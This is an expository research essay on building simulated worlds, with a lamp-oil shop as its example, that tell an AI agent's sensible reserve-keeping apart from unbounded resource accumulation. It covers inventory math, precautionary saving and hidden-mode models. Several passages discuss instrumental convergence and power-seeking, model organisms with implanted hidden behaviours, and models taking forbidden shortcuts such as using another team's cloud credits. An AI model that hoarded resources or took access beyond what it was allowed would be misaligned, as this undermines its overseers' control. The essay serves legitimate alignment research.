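# Unannounced shocks and changing goals in simulated worlds: rewarding agents that prepare

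## Agents, episodes and why most simulations give reserves no use

Much research on artificial intelligence uses simulated worlds, which are programs that keep track of a situation, accept an agent's actions and compute what happens next. An agent is a program that observes such a world and chooses actions in it. In some of these worlds, conditions change without notice. A shock is a change in how the world works that the agent did not cause, such as a supplier stopping deliveries or demand doubling. A goal shift is a change in what earns reward. For example, the designers may start rewarding the agent for something else while letting it keep everything it owns. After either change, an agent that holds a reserve (cash, stock, tools or fuel beyond its present need) may do much better than one that holds none.

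Such worlds interest researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. An old argument in that field is that capable agents will tend to gather resources whatever their goals are, perhaps far more than people would accept. To test this, researchers need settings where gathering resources is sometimes sensible, so that they can tell preparation from unlimited accumulation. Most existing simulations don't provide such settings.

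### A shop that has to stay supplied

An agent might run a simulated shop that sells lamp oil. Each morning it sees its cash, the crates on the shelf and the wholesaler's price, and decides how many crates to order. Customers buy 20 crates a day. The shop, the customers and the wholesaler make up the environment. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of test worlds, describes an environment's behaviour by a transition function, $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, which gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state $s_t$ and the agent's action $a_t$. The survey's states are "latent", meaning that they can include facts the agent does not see, such as a designer's list of days on which the wholesaler will fail to deliver.

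After each action the environment returns a number, the reward. Here it is the day's takings less the day's spending. A policy is the rule that leads from what the agent observes to what it does; "order enough to bring the shelf up to 20 crates" is a policy, if a dull one. An episode is one run of the world from start to end, say 60 days of trading. The agent's task is to make the total reward over the episode, the return, as large as possible:

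$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the value of a state as the reward an agent can expect to accumulate from that state onwards. An effective agent chooses by value rather than by immediate reward, so it may build reserves even when doing so lowers today's reward. Suppose the agent orders 60 crates instead of 20. Today's reward drops by the price of 40 crates. Tomorrow's state may be worth more, but only if there is some later day when the shelf would otherwise be empty or the oil more expensive. The environment, not the agent's ability, determines whether such a day can come.

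### Trained agents and prompted agents

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same notation to describe two different kinds of policy. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network's weights determine the policy, and training adjusts them. In a language-model agent, the policy is a language model together with its prompt. The model takes in text describing the situation and outputs text naming an action.

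Reinforcement learning runs the shop thousands of times and shifts the weights towards actions that led to higher returns. Suppose the wholesaler fails on day 40 of every episode and the agent can see the date. After enough episodes, the policy will order extra on day 39. Nothing within an episode warns of the failure, but the policy has learned its date through training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a famous similar case, in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right rather than to seek the coin. The shop agent may likewise have learned only to buy on day 39, in which case its shelf will be empty if the designer moves the failure to day 25.

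A language-model agent may meet the shop only once. It then has no earlier episodes to draw on, but its training text describes many strikes, shortages and price spikes. It might order extra on the first morning because shops in general sometimes run out. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) warns that researchers may mistake what an agent already knew for something it learned in the environment if they don't separate the two. They could make the same mistake about caution, because an extra order can come from something the agent noticed about this wholesaler or from what it already knew about wholesalers in general.

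Training text helps agents more in some worlds than in others. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) reports that language-model agents performed much worse in environments unlike their training text, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the sliding game FrozenLake. Text covers shops thoroughly, so an agent will probably run one competently, but the same coverage will make it hard to trace where any particular precaution came from.

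Language-model agents can also fail to use information they find. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions inside the environments of three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50% of cases. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, they saw documentation offering the full solution in over 90% of attempts but used it in fewer than 7%. Some of that may be reluctance to cheat, which would not apply in a shop. Still, if deliveries arrive later every week and the agent keeps ordering 20 crates, we cannot conclude that it judged a failure unlikely, because it may have ignored the delays.

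The two kinds of agent overlap more than they used to. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* describes reinforcement learning as a primary way to fine-tune language-model agents (train them further for particular work). An agent trained this way can have both general expectations learned from text and a schedule learned in a training world much like the test.

### Why the extra crates are useless

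The agent has no use for a reserve in the ordinary version of the lamp-oil shop. The prompt states the task, which never changes. The wholesaler delivers any quantity every morning at the same price. The episode ends after 60 days, and any remaining stock disappears. Under these rules the dull policy is best, and each crate ordered beyond what it calls for ties up money and earns nothing.

Ready supply is the main reason reserves have no use, since an agent that can always buy what it needs has no shortage to cover. But limiting supply would not by itself make every kind of reserve useful. As long as the task is fixed and known, the agent can buy exactly what it requires and has no reason to keep tools or cash for a different one. A short episode leaves little time for anything to go wrong, or for a precaution to earn back its cost. Anything left when the episode ends is lost. This is part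 of the usual formal setting. *Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Network Control with Application-Driven Objectives* (2025), for instance, assumes an "episodic" problem, one that divides into independent episodes. Because the episodes are independent, stock left over on day 60 is worth nothing on the next day 1, so a good policy runs down its stock as the end approaches.

Worlds built around scarcity come closer to giving reserves a use, but they tend to fall short. In Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), *The Energy Society*, five language-model agents spend energy on every word they generate, earn it back by solving jobs, and shut down at zero unless another agent donates energy. Energy carries over between rounds, so a reserve protects an agent against a run of failed jobs. But the competitive version instructs each agent to maximise its own energy, which makes saving the task itself,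 so a large balance is not evidence of preparation. The rules also stay the same throughout a run. A standard run lasts 30 rounds with 12 new jobs in each, and the "scarcity" variant offers only 6 in every round, so agents have no earlier period of plenty in which to save.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave their agents no goal. On a 30-by-30 grid, moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1, and producing offspring used 150. Agents died when their energy reached zero, and energy sources grew back. In an abundant version of this world, with agents running on the small model GPT-4o-mini, most reproduced soon after reaching 150 units, while a substantial minority first saved up far more. Masumori and Ikegami read this as a range of strategies, some of them conservative. They may be right, but hardly any agents died in that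 world, so agents had little need for extra energy. The same pattern would appear if some agents were simply slow to choose reproduction, and with so little risk of death, the result can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### The argument that almost any goal needs resources

The reason for taking this trouble goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One of these is a drive to acquire resources. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so the robot has a reason to get both even though its goal mentions neither.

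Bostrom (2012) stated the claim in general form in *The Superintelligent Will* as the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom included resource acquisition among these goals, but people often omit his qualification that an agent without an easy way to acquire resources may find that gathering more is not worth the effort. The worrying case is an agent that can keep gathering with no relevant drawback. Bostrom noted that even if its whole goal were to make 32 paperclips, it could go on acquiring resources indefinitely and use them to check again and again that there really are 32. A penalty for holding resources gives such an agent a reason to stop gathering.

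Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) expressed the argument mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. In their model, an agent's resources determine which actions it can take, and the agent picks the feasible sequence of actions that leads to the best final state. Extra resources never hurt, because they only widen the choice, and they have positive value when the best strategy includes an action that requires them. In the shop, extra stock can hurt because crates cost money, whereas unused resources in the model carry over for free. Extra stock also brings no benefit there, because with a reliable wholesaler the best strategy contains no action that needs a full stockroom. An agent that keeps no extra oil in the shop is therefore not evidence against Omohundro and Bostrom, since under their argument it has no reason to keep any.

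Real agents may not behave as the argument suggests. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that the thesis conflates the claim that resources would help with many goals with the claim that agents will actually pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank. Even an agent that wants some resources may not want enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad also describes an experiment in which an agent learned to open chests with keys and then, in a world with plenty of keys, kept collecting them out of habit and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that modern language models would do the same, partly because GPT-4o, when asked, replied that hoarding keys would be counterproductive. One sentence about a hypothetical game is weak evidence of what a model would do over 60 days of ordering stock, so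 this has to be tested by running the full 60 days.

### Building the failure on purpose

Alignment researchers study failures that they suspect but cannot yet observe cleanly by building "model organisms", which are models or settings designed to show those failures. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger compared this to recreating a disease in laboratory mice in order to understand it. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a post from the AI company Anthropic that made the case for the method, describes a range of realism. In the least realistic cases, researchers explicitly train or prompt a model to misbehave, which shows only that the model can misbehave. In the most realistic, the misbehaviour appears despite training meant to prevent it. Model organisms are attractive because researchers know the ground truth, which *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*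 (2026) notes they often do not when misbehaviour arises naturally. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide known answers on a larger scale, having implanted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour across 56 language models.

Whether an agent hoards depends as much on the setting as on the model. An agent that keeps no reserve in the calm shop may have correctly judged that it needs none, or it may be unable to plan ahead. An agent that fills the stockroom may be mistakenly cautious, or it may gather from habit. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a second shop that is identical except that a reserve is useful there.

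*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) used this kind of matched comparison on a related question. It gave ten language models office-like computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's cloud credits to cover a budget gap. In one pair of versions, the rules permitted the shortcut and only its usefulness differed. Models took the shortcut in about 8% of runs when it was useful and about 0.5% when it was useless, a drop of 7.6 percentage points. So usefulness mattered, although the comparison cannot exclude every other cause, and the paper stresses that behaviour alone does not establish an agent's reason. The tasks were also short, with no long-running memory and no irreversible consequences outside the test.

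A reserve is harder to study than a shortcut because its use comes later. In the cloud-credit task, the agent could see the gap it had to fill. If the designer writes in the shop's prompt that the wholesaler will close on day 40, ordering ahead becomes part of the instructions, and an agent that does so has shown only that it can follow them. If the wholesaler never closes, preparing is a loss. The designer therefore has to make future contingencies happen and affect the result without announcing them.

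We also need to measure what an agent expects, because the size of its reserve doesn't show why it holds one. Suppose two agents each hold 100 spare crates. One puts the chance of a supply failure at one in two, so its stock looks like ordinary prudence. The other puts the chance at one in a thousand, so its stock needs some other explanation unless running out would be ruinous.

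## When a reserve is worth its cost

A reserve breaks even at some probability of a supply failure. A designer who knows that probability can build some worlds where failure is more likely and others where it is less likely.

Suppose customers of the lamp-oil shop now want 10 crates on an ordinary day. The agent orders each evening, and the wholesaler delivers before the shop opens. On a crisis day customers want 60 crates and the wholesaler sells nothing more until evening, so the shop can sell only what is already on its shelves. Each crate left over at closing time costs h = 1 to hold. Each crate the shop is short costs b = 30 in lost profit and goodwill. A crisis lasts one day and starts with the same probability p every day.

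| Crates at opening | Cost on an ordinary day | Cost on a crisis day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1,500 (50 missing) |
| 60 | 50 (50 left over) | 0 |

At p = 5%, opening with 10 crates costs 75 a day on average and opening with 60 costs 47.5, so the 50 extra crates gain 27.5 a day. At p = 2% the averages are 30 and 49, and the same crates lose 19 a day. In general, one more crate saves b on a crisis day and costs h on an ordinary one, so it pays when

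$$p\,b > (1-p)\,h, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{h}{b+h} = \frac{1}{31} \approx 3.2\%.$$

The same inequality can also be run backwards, from the stock an agent holds to the probability it seems to attach to a crisis.

This is the newsvendor rule, named after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newsvendor Inventory Problem* derives it one unit at a time, using a Christmas ornament that costs $55 and sells for $80 before the holiday and $40 afterwards. The shop loses $15 on each ornament left over at Christmas and misses $25 of profit on each one it runs short. It should therefore order another only while the chance of selling it before Christmas is above 15/(15 + 25), or 37.5%. The seventh ornament has a 55% chance of selling by then and the eighth has a 25% chance, so the shop orders seven.

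In the oil shop, each of the 50 extra crates has the same chance of selling, so either all of them are worth holding or none are. The 61st crate never sells, so even an agent certain of a crisis tomorrow should stop at 60. Researchers can use that limit to distinguish preparation from accumulation. More realistic models keep this structure. Schmitt, Snyder and Shen (2010), in *Inventory systems with stochastic demand and supply*, find that the newsvendor ratio still governs the central trade-off when demand varies and the supplier sometimes fails completely. Mogre (2025), in *Inventory Control under Supplier Disruption Risk*, proves that the best policy for a related problem is to refill to a target level, but the proof does not establish how easily an agent could find that level by trial and error.

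A good policy can lose money in a single episode. Over 60 days, the extra crates return more than they cost only if there are at least two crises. At p = 5%, a reserve is sensible, but it loses money in the roughly 19% of episodes that have fewer than two. At p = 2%, about 34% of episodes have two or more, so the reserve makes money in those even though it was a bad bet.

### Removing one condition at a time

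The reserve is worthwhile at p = 5% because unsold crates don't spoil, nobody sells oil during a crisis, a missing crate does far more harm than a spare one, and the episode is long enough. Changing any of these conditions can make the reserve a net loss.

If lamp oil spoiled overnight, the agent would have to buy 50 new crates every evening and throw them away on most days. At a price of 10 a crate, an unused crate would cost 10 instead of 1. The threshold would rise to 25%, and the reserve would lose 400 a day at p = 5%. *Inventory optimization for perishables subject to supply disruptions* (Atan and Rousseau, 2015) studies a retailer that sells perishable goods, with steady demand and a supplier that fails at random. The best stock depends on the same costs, h and b, but it never exceeds what the retailer can sell before the goods spoil. In the paper's main numerical case, the best stock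 is three days' demand for long-lasting goods and two days' demand for goods that keep only two days.

If the wholesaler delivered within the hour at the usual price, even during a crisis, the reserve would be as useless as in the calm shop. A more expensive emergency supply would weaken the case for a reserve but not remove it. If each emergency crate cost 5 more than usual, an agent without a reserve would lose 5 per crate instead of 30, and the threshold would be about 17%. Tomlin (2006), in *On the Value of Mitigation and Contingency Strategies*, compares holding stock with buying from a second supplier that is reliable but more expensive. If the main supplier works the same share of the time overall, the second supplier becomes a better choice than holding stock as failures become rarer and longer. An agent with an empty stockroom may therefore have prepared well, which researchers would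 miss if they counted only crates.

A shortage must also be expensive enough to justify the reserve. Even when a missing crate costs ten times as much as a spare one (b = 10), the threshold is about 9%, so the reserve loses money at p = 5%. At that probability, b has to be above 19.

The threshold does not depend on the length of the episode, because the shop pays for each day's spare and missing crates that same day. Length matters when preparation has an upfront cost. Suppose the extra crates need a cellar that costs 550 to dig. At an average gain of 27.5 a day, the cellar takes 20 days to pay for itself, so the agent should dig it in a 60-day episode but not in a 10-day one. Short episodes also give researchers little to observe, since at p = 5% about 60% of 10-day episodes contain no crisis.

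### Why uncertainty alone is not enough

The shop agent optimizes only its average result, but people are usually more cautious. Economists use the term precautionary saving for what people put aside because the future is uncertain. Leland (1968) showed in *Saving and Uncertainty* that disliking risk is not enough to make someone save more as uncertainty grows.

Marginal utility is the benefit a person gets from one more unit of spending. A saver compares marginal utility today with its average across possible futures, and moves money to whichever period has the higher value. Uncertainty therefore increases saving only if it raises that average. This happens when marginal utility is convex, meaning that it rises faster the further spending falls.

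Consider someone who has 10 to spend this year, expects exactly 10 next year and earns no interest on savings. The two years are equal, so this person has no reason to save. Now suppose next year's income will be either 5 or 15, with equal chances.

- If utility is quadratic, with marginal utility equal to 20 minus spending, the two possible values are 15 and 5. They average 10, the same as before. This person dislikes risk but still saves nothing.
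- If utility is logarithmic, marginal utility is 1 divided by spending, which gives 0.20 and 0.067. The average rises from 0.10 to 0.133, and this person saves about 1.12.
- If utility is linear, marginal utility never changes, and neither does saving.

Kimball (1989), in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, named this tendency prudence, "the propensity to prepare and forearm oneself" under uncertainty, and distinguished it from risk aversion, how much a person dislikes uncertainty. For a utility function v, prudence is $-v'''/v''$. A small risk affects saving about as much as a certain loss equal to half the risk's variance multiplied by prudence. For the logarithmic saver, that loss is about 2.25, so the gamble between 5 and 15 leads to the same saving as a certain income of about 7.75.

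Ventura and Horioka (2025), in *Do Non-Prudent Consumers Ever Engage in Precautionary Saving?*, point out that many real risks, such as unemployment, can only bring losses. A risk-averse person saves against these even without prudence, which affects only how much they save. If next year's income could be 5 or 10, the quadratic saver's average marginal utility would rise to 12.5, and this person would save, partly because average income has fallen. The linear saver would still save nothing, because a unit next year is worth as much as a unit this year.

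Like the linear saver, an agent that maximises expected profit has no reason to prepare just because the future is uncertain. To give it one, the world has to make a shortage cost more than a surplus of the same size. The shop does this by closing the wholesaler, because being 50 crates short then costs 1,500, while having 50 too many costs only 50. Bankruptcy and irreversible losses can have a similar effect.

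*Liquidity Constraints and Precautionary Saving* (Carroll and Kimball, 2001) shows that a limit on borrowing makes even the quadratic saver cautious. Someone who cannot borrow has to absorb a loss all at once, and saving a little more makes them less likely to reach the limit. The proofs assume that marginal utility falls as spending rises, so they don't cover linear reward, but the shop shows that a closed market can have a similar effect. Carroll and Kimball also note that many households give precaution as their main reason for saving, although relatively few report having been unable to borrow. Likewise, a reserve can be sensible in an episode where no crisis comes.

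Adding more dangers does not always strengthen the motive. A later paper with the same title, *Liquidity Constraints and Precautionary Saving* (Carroll, Holm and Kimball, 2020), gives the example of a retiree with a guaranteed income who would otherwise spend their savings down to zero, where the borrowing limit takes effect. If large nursing-home bills are possible, the retiree may save so much that the limit no longer matters. A designer who adds a second kind of crisis shouldn't assume that the best reserve will grow to match.

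### What the threat of bankruptcy changes

How much a bankruptcy rule rewards preparation depends on how much time is left. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent whose gains and losses change its budget and whose run ends when the budget reaches zero. The agent maximises its expected total reward, so nothing in its goal favours caution or gambling. The bankruptcy rule gives it a reason to play safe, because going broke forfeits all later rewards, but also a reason to take risks, because it can never lose more than it has.

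With a large budget, neither effect matters, and the agent picks the action with the highest average reward. With a small budget, it chooses safer actions when many rounds are left, even if that lowers its average reward per round, and takes more risk when few are left.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues illustrate this with two coins. The silver coin always pays 1, and the golden coin wins or loses 10 with equal probability. A player with a budget of 1 and three rounds to go should start with the golden coin, even though it pays nothing on average, because the player can lose only 1. Starting with the golden coin gives an expected final wealth of about 6.88, compared with 6.50 for starting with silver. With ten rounds to go, the player should start with silver.

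They also gave the game to five language models. When told to take as long as they needed, the three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold in the three-round game and silver in the ten-round game. When told to answer quickly, they chose silver in the three-round game too. The two models without extended reasoning, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, chose silver both times. The paper presents this as an illustration, not a statistical result. The prompt stated every rule and the number of rounds, so the test shows that these models could work out the effect when given the rules, which is easier than noticing it while running a shop.

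The shop has the same problem near the end of an episode. Suppose it has 200 in cash, closes for good if it cannot cover its losses, and otherwise expects to earn 100 a day. On the last day, it can lose only the 200 in a crisis. At p = 5%, going without a reserve costs 10 on average, while the 50 extra crates cost 47.5, so the agent should drop them. With 40 days still to come, bankruptcy would also forfeit about 4,000 in earnings. Going without a reserve then costs about 210 on average, so the agent should keep the crates. The reserve stops being worth its cost about eight days from the end.

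An owner who remained liable for the full 1,500 would want the crates on the last day too. Raising the penalty for a shortage would not change the agent's behavior, because it has nothing more to lose. Jarne Ornia and colleagues find that the designer would have to reward safe outcomes instead, and that this works reliably only if the agent can take some action that avoids the bad outcome. It may be simpler to keep crises away from the end of the episode.

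### Checking whether a reserve mattered

After a crisis, researchers will want to know whether the agent's reserve made any difference. They can find out with a fork test. They copy the whole run just before the shock, remove the reserve from one copy, let both continue and compare the results:

$$D = \bar G_{\text{kept}} - \bar G_{\text{removed}} - V$$

Each $\bar G$ is the average return from the fork onwards, and V is what the removed goods would cost at ordinary prices. Without V, any stock would seem to matter just because it is worth money. A reserve is decisive if D is larger than the differences that chance produces between identical copies.

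Both copies should face the same shock and, as far as possible, the same random events. The fork must come late enough that the agent has no time to rebuild what it lost. A language-model agent may act differently each time, so researchers should continue each copy several times. They must also correct any notes the agent made about its stock, or it will plan around crates that no longer exist.

In the shop's crisis, D for the 50 extra crates is 1,500. Suppose instead that an agent holds 500 extra crates, and demand jumps to 60 while the wholesaler keeps delivering within the hour. The copy without the reserve buys what it needs at the usual price. D is slightly negative because the copy with the reserve pays to store its crates, so this reserve is not decisive despite its size.

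An agent with 200 extra crates in the original crisis has 150 that no crisis could use. Removing all 200 gives a large positive D, which would make the whole stock look justified, but removing only those 150 gives a negative D. Researchers therefore need to test parts of a reserve as well as the whole.

No reserve can help with some shocks. If a new law bans lamp oil on day 40, the shop closes in both copies and the crates prevent no losses. If customers suddenly want 10,000 crates, a reserve of 50 still prevents 1,500 in losses if the rules let the shop carry on, but it makes no difference if both copies go bankrupt. A reserve can also fail during a long closure, especially when goods spoil. In Atan and Rousseau's main case, where goods keep for four periods, raising the supplier's chance of recovering each period from 20% to 80% cut the lowest achievable cost by 89%, while lowering its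 chance of failing from 80% to 20% cut that cost by only 22%.

The fork test evaluates the reserve in one particular crisis, not the agent's decision to hold it. An agent that stocked up before the ban may have made a reasonable choice with the information it had. At p = 2%, the test would show that the 50 extra crates were decisive in every ordinary crisis, but an agent that always held them would lose an average of 19 a day.

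## Kinds of change an agent has not been told about

The break-even rule requires one fact about the future, the probability p of a crisis, which the shop agent has known so far. An agent facing an unannounced shock may know less. The word "unforeseen" covers at least three situations, all of which can arise in the lamp-oil shop.

Sometimes the agent doesn't know only the date of a change. For example, it knows that a crisis starts on 5% of days, but not on which ones. That is enough to decide how large a reserve to hold, so it keeps 50 extra crates at all times.

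Sometimes the agent isn't told the odds but can learn them. Suppose it deals with a new wholesaler and begins by treating every value of p, the daily chance of a crisis, as equally likely. After n days without a crisis, it should put the chance of one tomorrow at 1/(n + 2). Holding extra crates breaks even when that chance is 1 in 31, so the agent should hold them at first and drop them after 30 quiet days. If the true rate is 5%, about 21% of episodes open with 30 quiet days, and in those the agent will drop the crates when it should have kept them.

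Sometimes an event is of a kind the agent has never considered. For example, the agent may have planned for closed wholesalers and sudden demand, but not for the town council making its cash worthless by withdrawing all coins and issuing new ones. Its records contain nothing it could use to estimate the odds of this happening.

*Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) distinguishes never having thought of an event from giving it zero probability. Suppose someone tells the agent that the council might or might not withdraw the coins. An agent that had considered the idea and dismissed it has no reason to change its plans. An agent that had never thought of it may change them, even though the statement contains no information. An event can also be unforeseen if the agent could conceive of it but doesn't think of it when choosing. This case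 matters for language models, since their training text covers currency reforms along with nearly everything else. But the test is awkward to run on them, because a model may take any mention of coins in its prompt as a hint.

### Modes the agent cannot see

*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) points out that an environment that changes arbitrarily gives an agent no consistent signal to learn from. Every workable model therefore restricts change somehow. *DARLING* (2026) distinguishes drifting worlds, which change gradually, from worlds that change abruptly and stay the same in between. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (Padakandla, 2020) calls the moments of abrupt change changepoints. They divide time into regimes, each with its own fixed transition probabilities and rewards. Shocks are what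 Khetarpal and colleagues call passive changes, because the agent's behaviour does not influence them.

Choi, Yeung and Zhang, in *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a model of abrupt change called the hidden-mode Markov decision process. The world has a small number of modes, each with its own complete set of rules. The agent sees the state of the world but never the mode. Each period runs as follows:

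1. The agent observes the state and acts.
2. The current mode sets the probabilities of each next state and the average reward.
3. The mode stays or switches, with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current mode and not on the agent's action.

A full description lists the modes, states and actions; the rules for switching modes, moving between states and giving rewards; and the starting probabilities of modes and states. Choi and colleagues give the example of an elevator system with a morning rush, an evening rush and a quiet mode. The controller must infer the mode from who calls the elevator and where they get off.

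Restricting the model to a few modes makes learning easier. In the paper's main experiment, two traffic lights control a road narrowed to one lane. The problem has eight visible states, two actions and three modes, which differ in how often cars arrive from each side. By the paper's formulas, the hidden-mode model has 393 parameters here, against 1,152 for a general model with hidden states. Its learning algorithm therefore needed less data to become accurate, although the number of modes had to be set in advance.

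### What one late delivery is worth

Suppose the wholesaler has two modes, steady and strained. Each night, a steady wholesaler has a 5% chance of becoming strained, and a strained one has a 20% chance of recovering. In the long run, it is strained on 20% of days. A crisis comes on 1% of steady days and 10% of strained days, or 2.8% of all days, just below the 3.2% at which the reserve breaks even. Deliveries always arrive before opening time, but they are later than usual on 10% of steady days and 60% of strained days.

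The agent knows all these numbers but not the mode. It starts with a 20% belief that the wholesaler is strained, and then the morning's delivery comes late. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{strained} \mid \text{late}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = 60\%.$$

The mode may switch overnight, so the probability that the wholesaler is strained tomorrow is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 50%. The chance of a crisis tomorrow is then 5.5%. Buying 50 extra crates this evening has an expected gain of about 35.

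| Latest news | Strained today | Strained tomorrow | Crisis tomorrow | Hold the reserve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 2.8% | No |
| Late delivery | 60% | 50% | 5.5% | Yes |
| Next delivery on time | 31% | 28% | 3.5% | Yes |
| Another on time | 15% | 16% | 2.4% | No |

These figures leave out the weaker evidence from days without a crisis, but including it would not change any of the four decisions. One late delivery justifies a reserve for two nights.

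Amiri and Magnússon (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, study a model in which hidden modes follow a Markov chain. The agent knows neither the switching probabilities nor the rules of each mode, and it chooses actions from the visible state alone. They prove that in the worst case no method can guess the mode better than chance. However, their proof uses a world whose modes have identical transitions, so the sequence of states does not depend on the mode. The proof does not rule out tracking a mode that does affect the states, such as when a strained wholesaler delivers late.

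Their main result is that standard learning algorithms settle on the best policy for an averaged environment, with each mode weighted by how often it occurs. This seems too strong as a general claim. The result relies on averaging transitions and rewards separately, which works if the world draws a new mode each day. When modes last, the mode that brings the agent into a state may also determine the reward there, and separate averaging loses that connection. Still, the result describes the danger well. A shop agent that responds only to the average sees a 2.8% risk every day and never holds a reserve. If the designer includes today's delivery time in the visible state, even this simple agent can learn that crises tend to follow late deliveries.

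### Regimes of irregular length

In both models, the chance of a switch depends on the current mode but not on how long it has lasted. *An Adaptive Deep RL Method for Non-Stationary Environments with Piecewise Stable Context* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) drops this assumption. Its latent situational Markov decision process divides an episode into segments. At the start of each segment, the world draws a length and a context, meaning the hidden conditions that set the rules, from fixed distributions. The context then stays the same until the segment ends.

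The agent has to infer when the current segment began as well as its context. Chen and colleagues' method, SeCBAD, assigns a probability to every possible starting time and ignores earlier data when evaluating each one. Each new observation raises the probability of the starting times that predicted it best. They tested these estimates in a 4-by-5 grid where the square with the highest reward changed at random intervals. SeCBAD located the new square sooner than a method that pooled all its past data. It also outperformed earlier methods on simulated running tasks, and in a test of controlling video-call bandwidth it performed nearly as well as an agent that could see the network's condition.

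An agent that can hold stock can prepare for a change even when it can predict neither the date of the change nor the next context. Chen and colleagues write that because such changes are unpredictable, an agent can at best detect them and adapt. That is reasonable for their running tasks, where the agent cannot store anything useful for the next direction. But suppose an agent can hold stock, segments last between 20 and 30 days, with each length equally likely, and one new segment in four opens with a crisis. If crises never happen at other times, the agent has no reason to hold a reserve before day 20. By the evening of day 24, the chance that a new segment starts the next day has reached one in seven, so the chance of a crisis is 3.6%, and the agent should now buy the 50 extra crates.

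### Detecting a change and anticipating one

Most algorithms for changing worlds react to change. According to *DARLING*, some steadily give less weight to old data, while others restart learning at intervals or when they detect a change. Some also need to know in advance how often the world changes. In a test of unannounced shocks, supplying that number would reveal part of the hidden schedule.

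*Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) notes that detection methods have to balance false alarms against delay. In the shop, a missed crisis costs 30 times as much as a needless reserve, so the agent should accept up to 30 false alarms for each crisis it catches.

What the agent detects matters as much as how quickly it detects it. By the time customers are queuing for 60 crates, the wholesaler has stopped selling, so even instant detection of the crisis comes too late. If the agent detects earlier that the wholesaler is strained, it can still buy. A reacting agent can prepare well if a sign precedes the shock and the agent has learned what that sign predicts. If there is no sign, the agent has to hold a reserve in advance or face the shock without one.

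*Diagnose, Recover, Certify* describes changes that an agent cannot detect just by watching, because its observations contain no information about them. A more sensitive statistical test would not help. Suppose the wholesaler can no longer fill any order above 30 crates. An agent that orders 10 each evening will never find out. To find out, it would have to place a large order, which would also give it some of the reserve it needs.

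### Foragers that leave before the food runs out

In prospective learning, a learner has to anticipate change. It uses past data to choose a sequence of rules, one for each future time, rather than a single rule that will keep working, and its score depends on its losses over that future. *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (Bai, Shuai and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which the correct answers reverse every 10 steps. A learner that receives the time as an input can learn this pattern.

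How the agent receives the time also matters. Bai, Shuai and colleagues found that sine and cosine functions of time worked best for the repeating task, and powers of time for a steady trend. Whoever chooses these functions is therefore guessing what kind of change will come.

A foraging task also tested anticipation. An agent moves along a track of seven cells with two food patches, three cells apart. Food becomes available at alternating patches every 10 steps and then dwindles. The agent gets a single life, with no resets. It should leave a patch while some food remains, so that it reaches the other patch just as the food there peaks. It gets no reward during the walk but more later.

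A standard learning agent did not find this pattern. A prospective agent without a clock did better but left a few steps too early. With a clock, it left at the right times.

In *Optimal Control of the Future via Prospective Learning with Control*, Bai, Acharyya and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison on the same track. They measured regret, which Padakandla defines as the best expected total reward minus the reward the agent collects, and averaged it per step over a limited stretch of the future. Their agent moved at random for 200 steps, then learned to predict the immediate reward at each place and time, as well as the total reward to follow. It used these predictions to compare possible routes several steps ahead.

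They compared it with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms (fitted Q-iteration, soft actor-critic and proximal policy optimization), each with and without time as an input.

| Agent | Regret after learning | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Prospective agent | Zero | About 20 steps after the 200 random ones |
| Standard algorithms with time | Zero | Slower by orders of magnitude |
| Standard algorithms without time | Stayed above zero | More experience did not help |

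A version of the prospective agent that kept moving at random while it learned needed about four times as much data.

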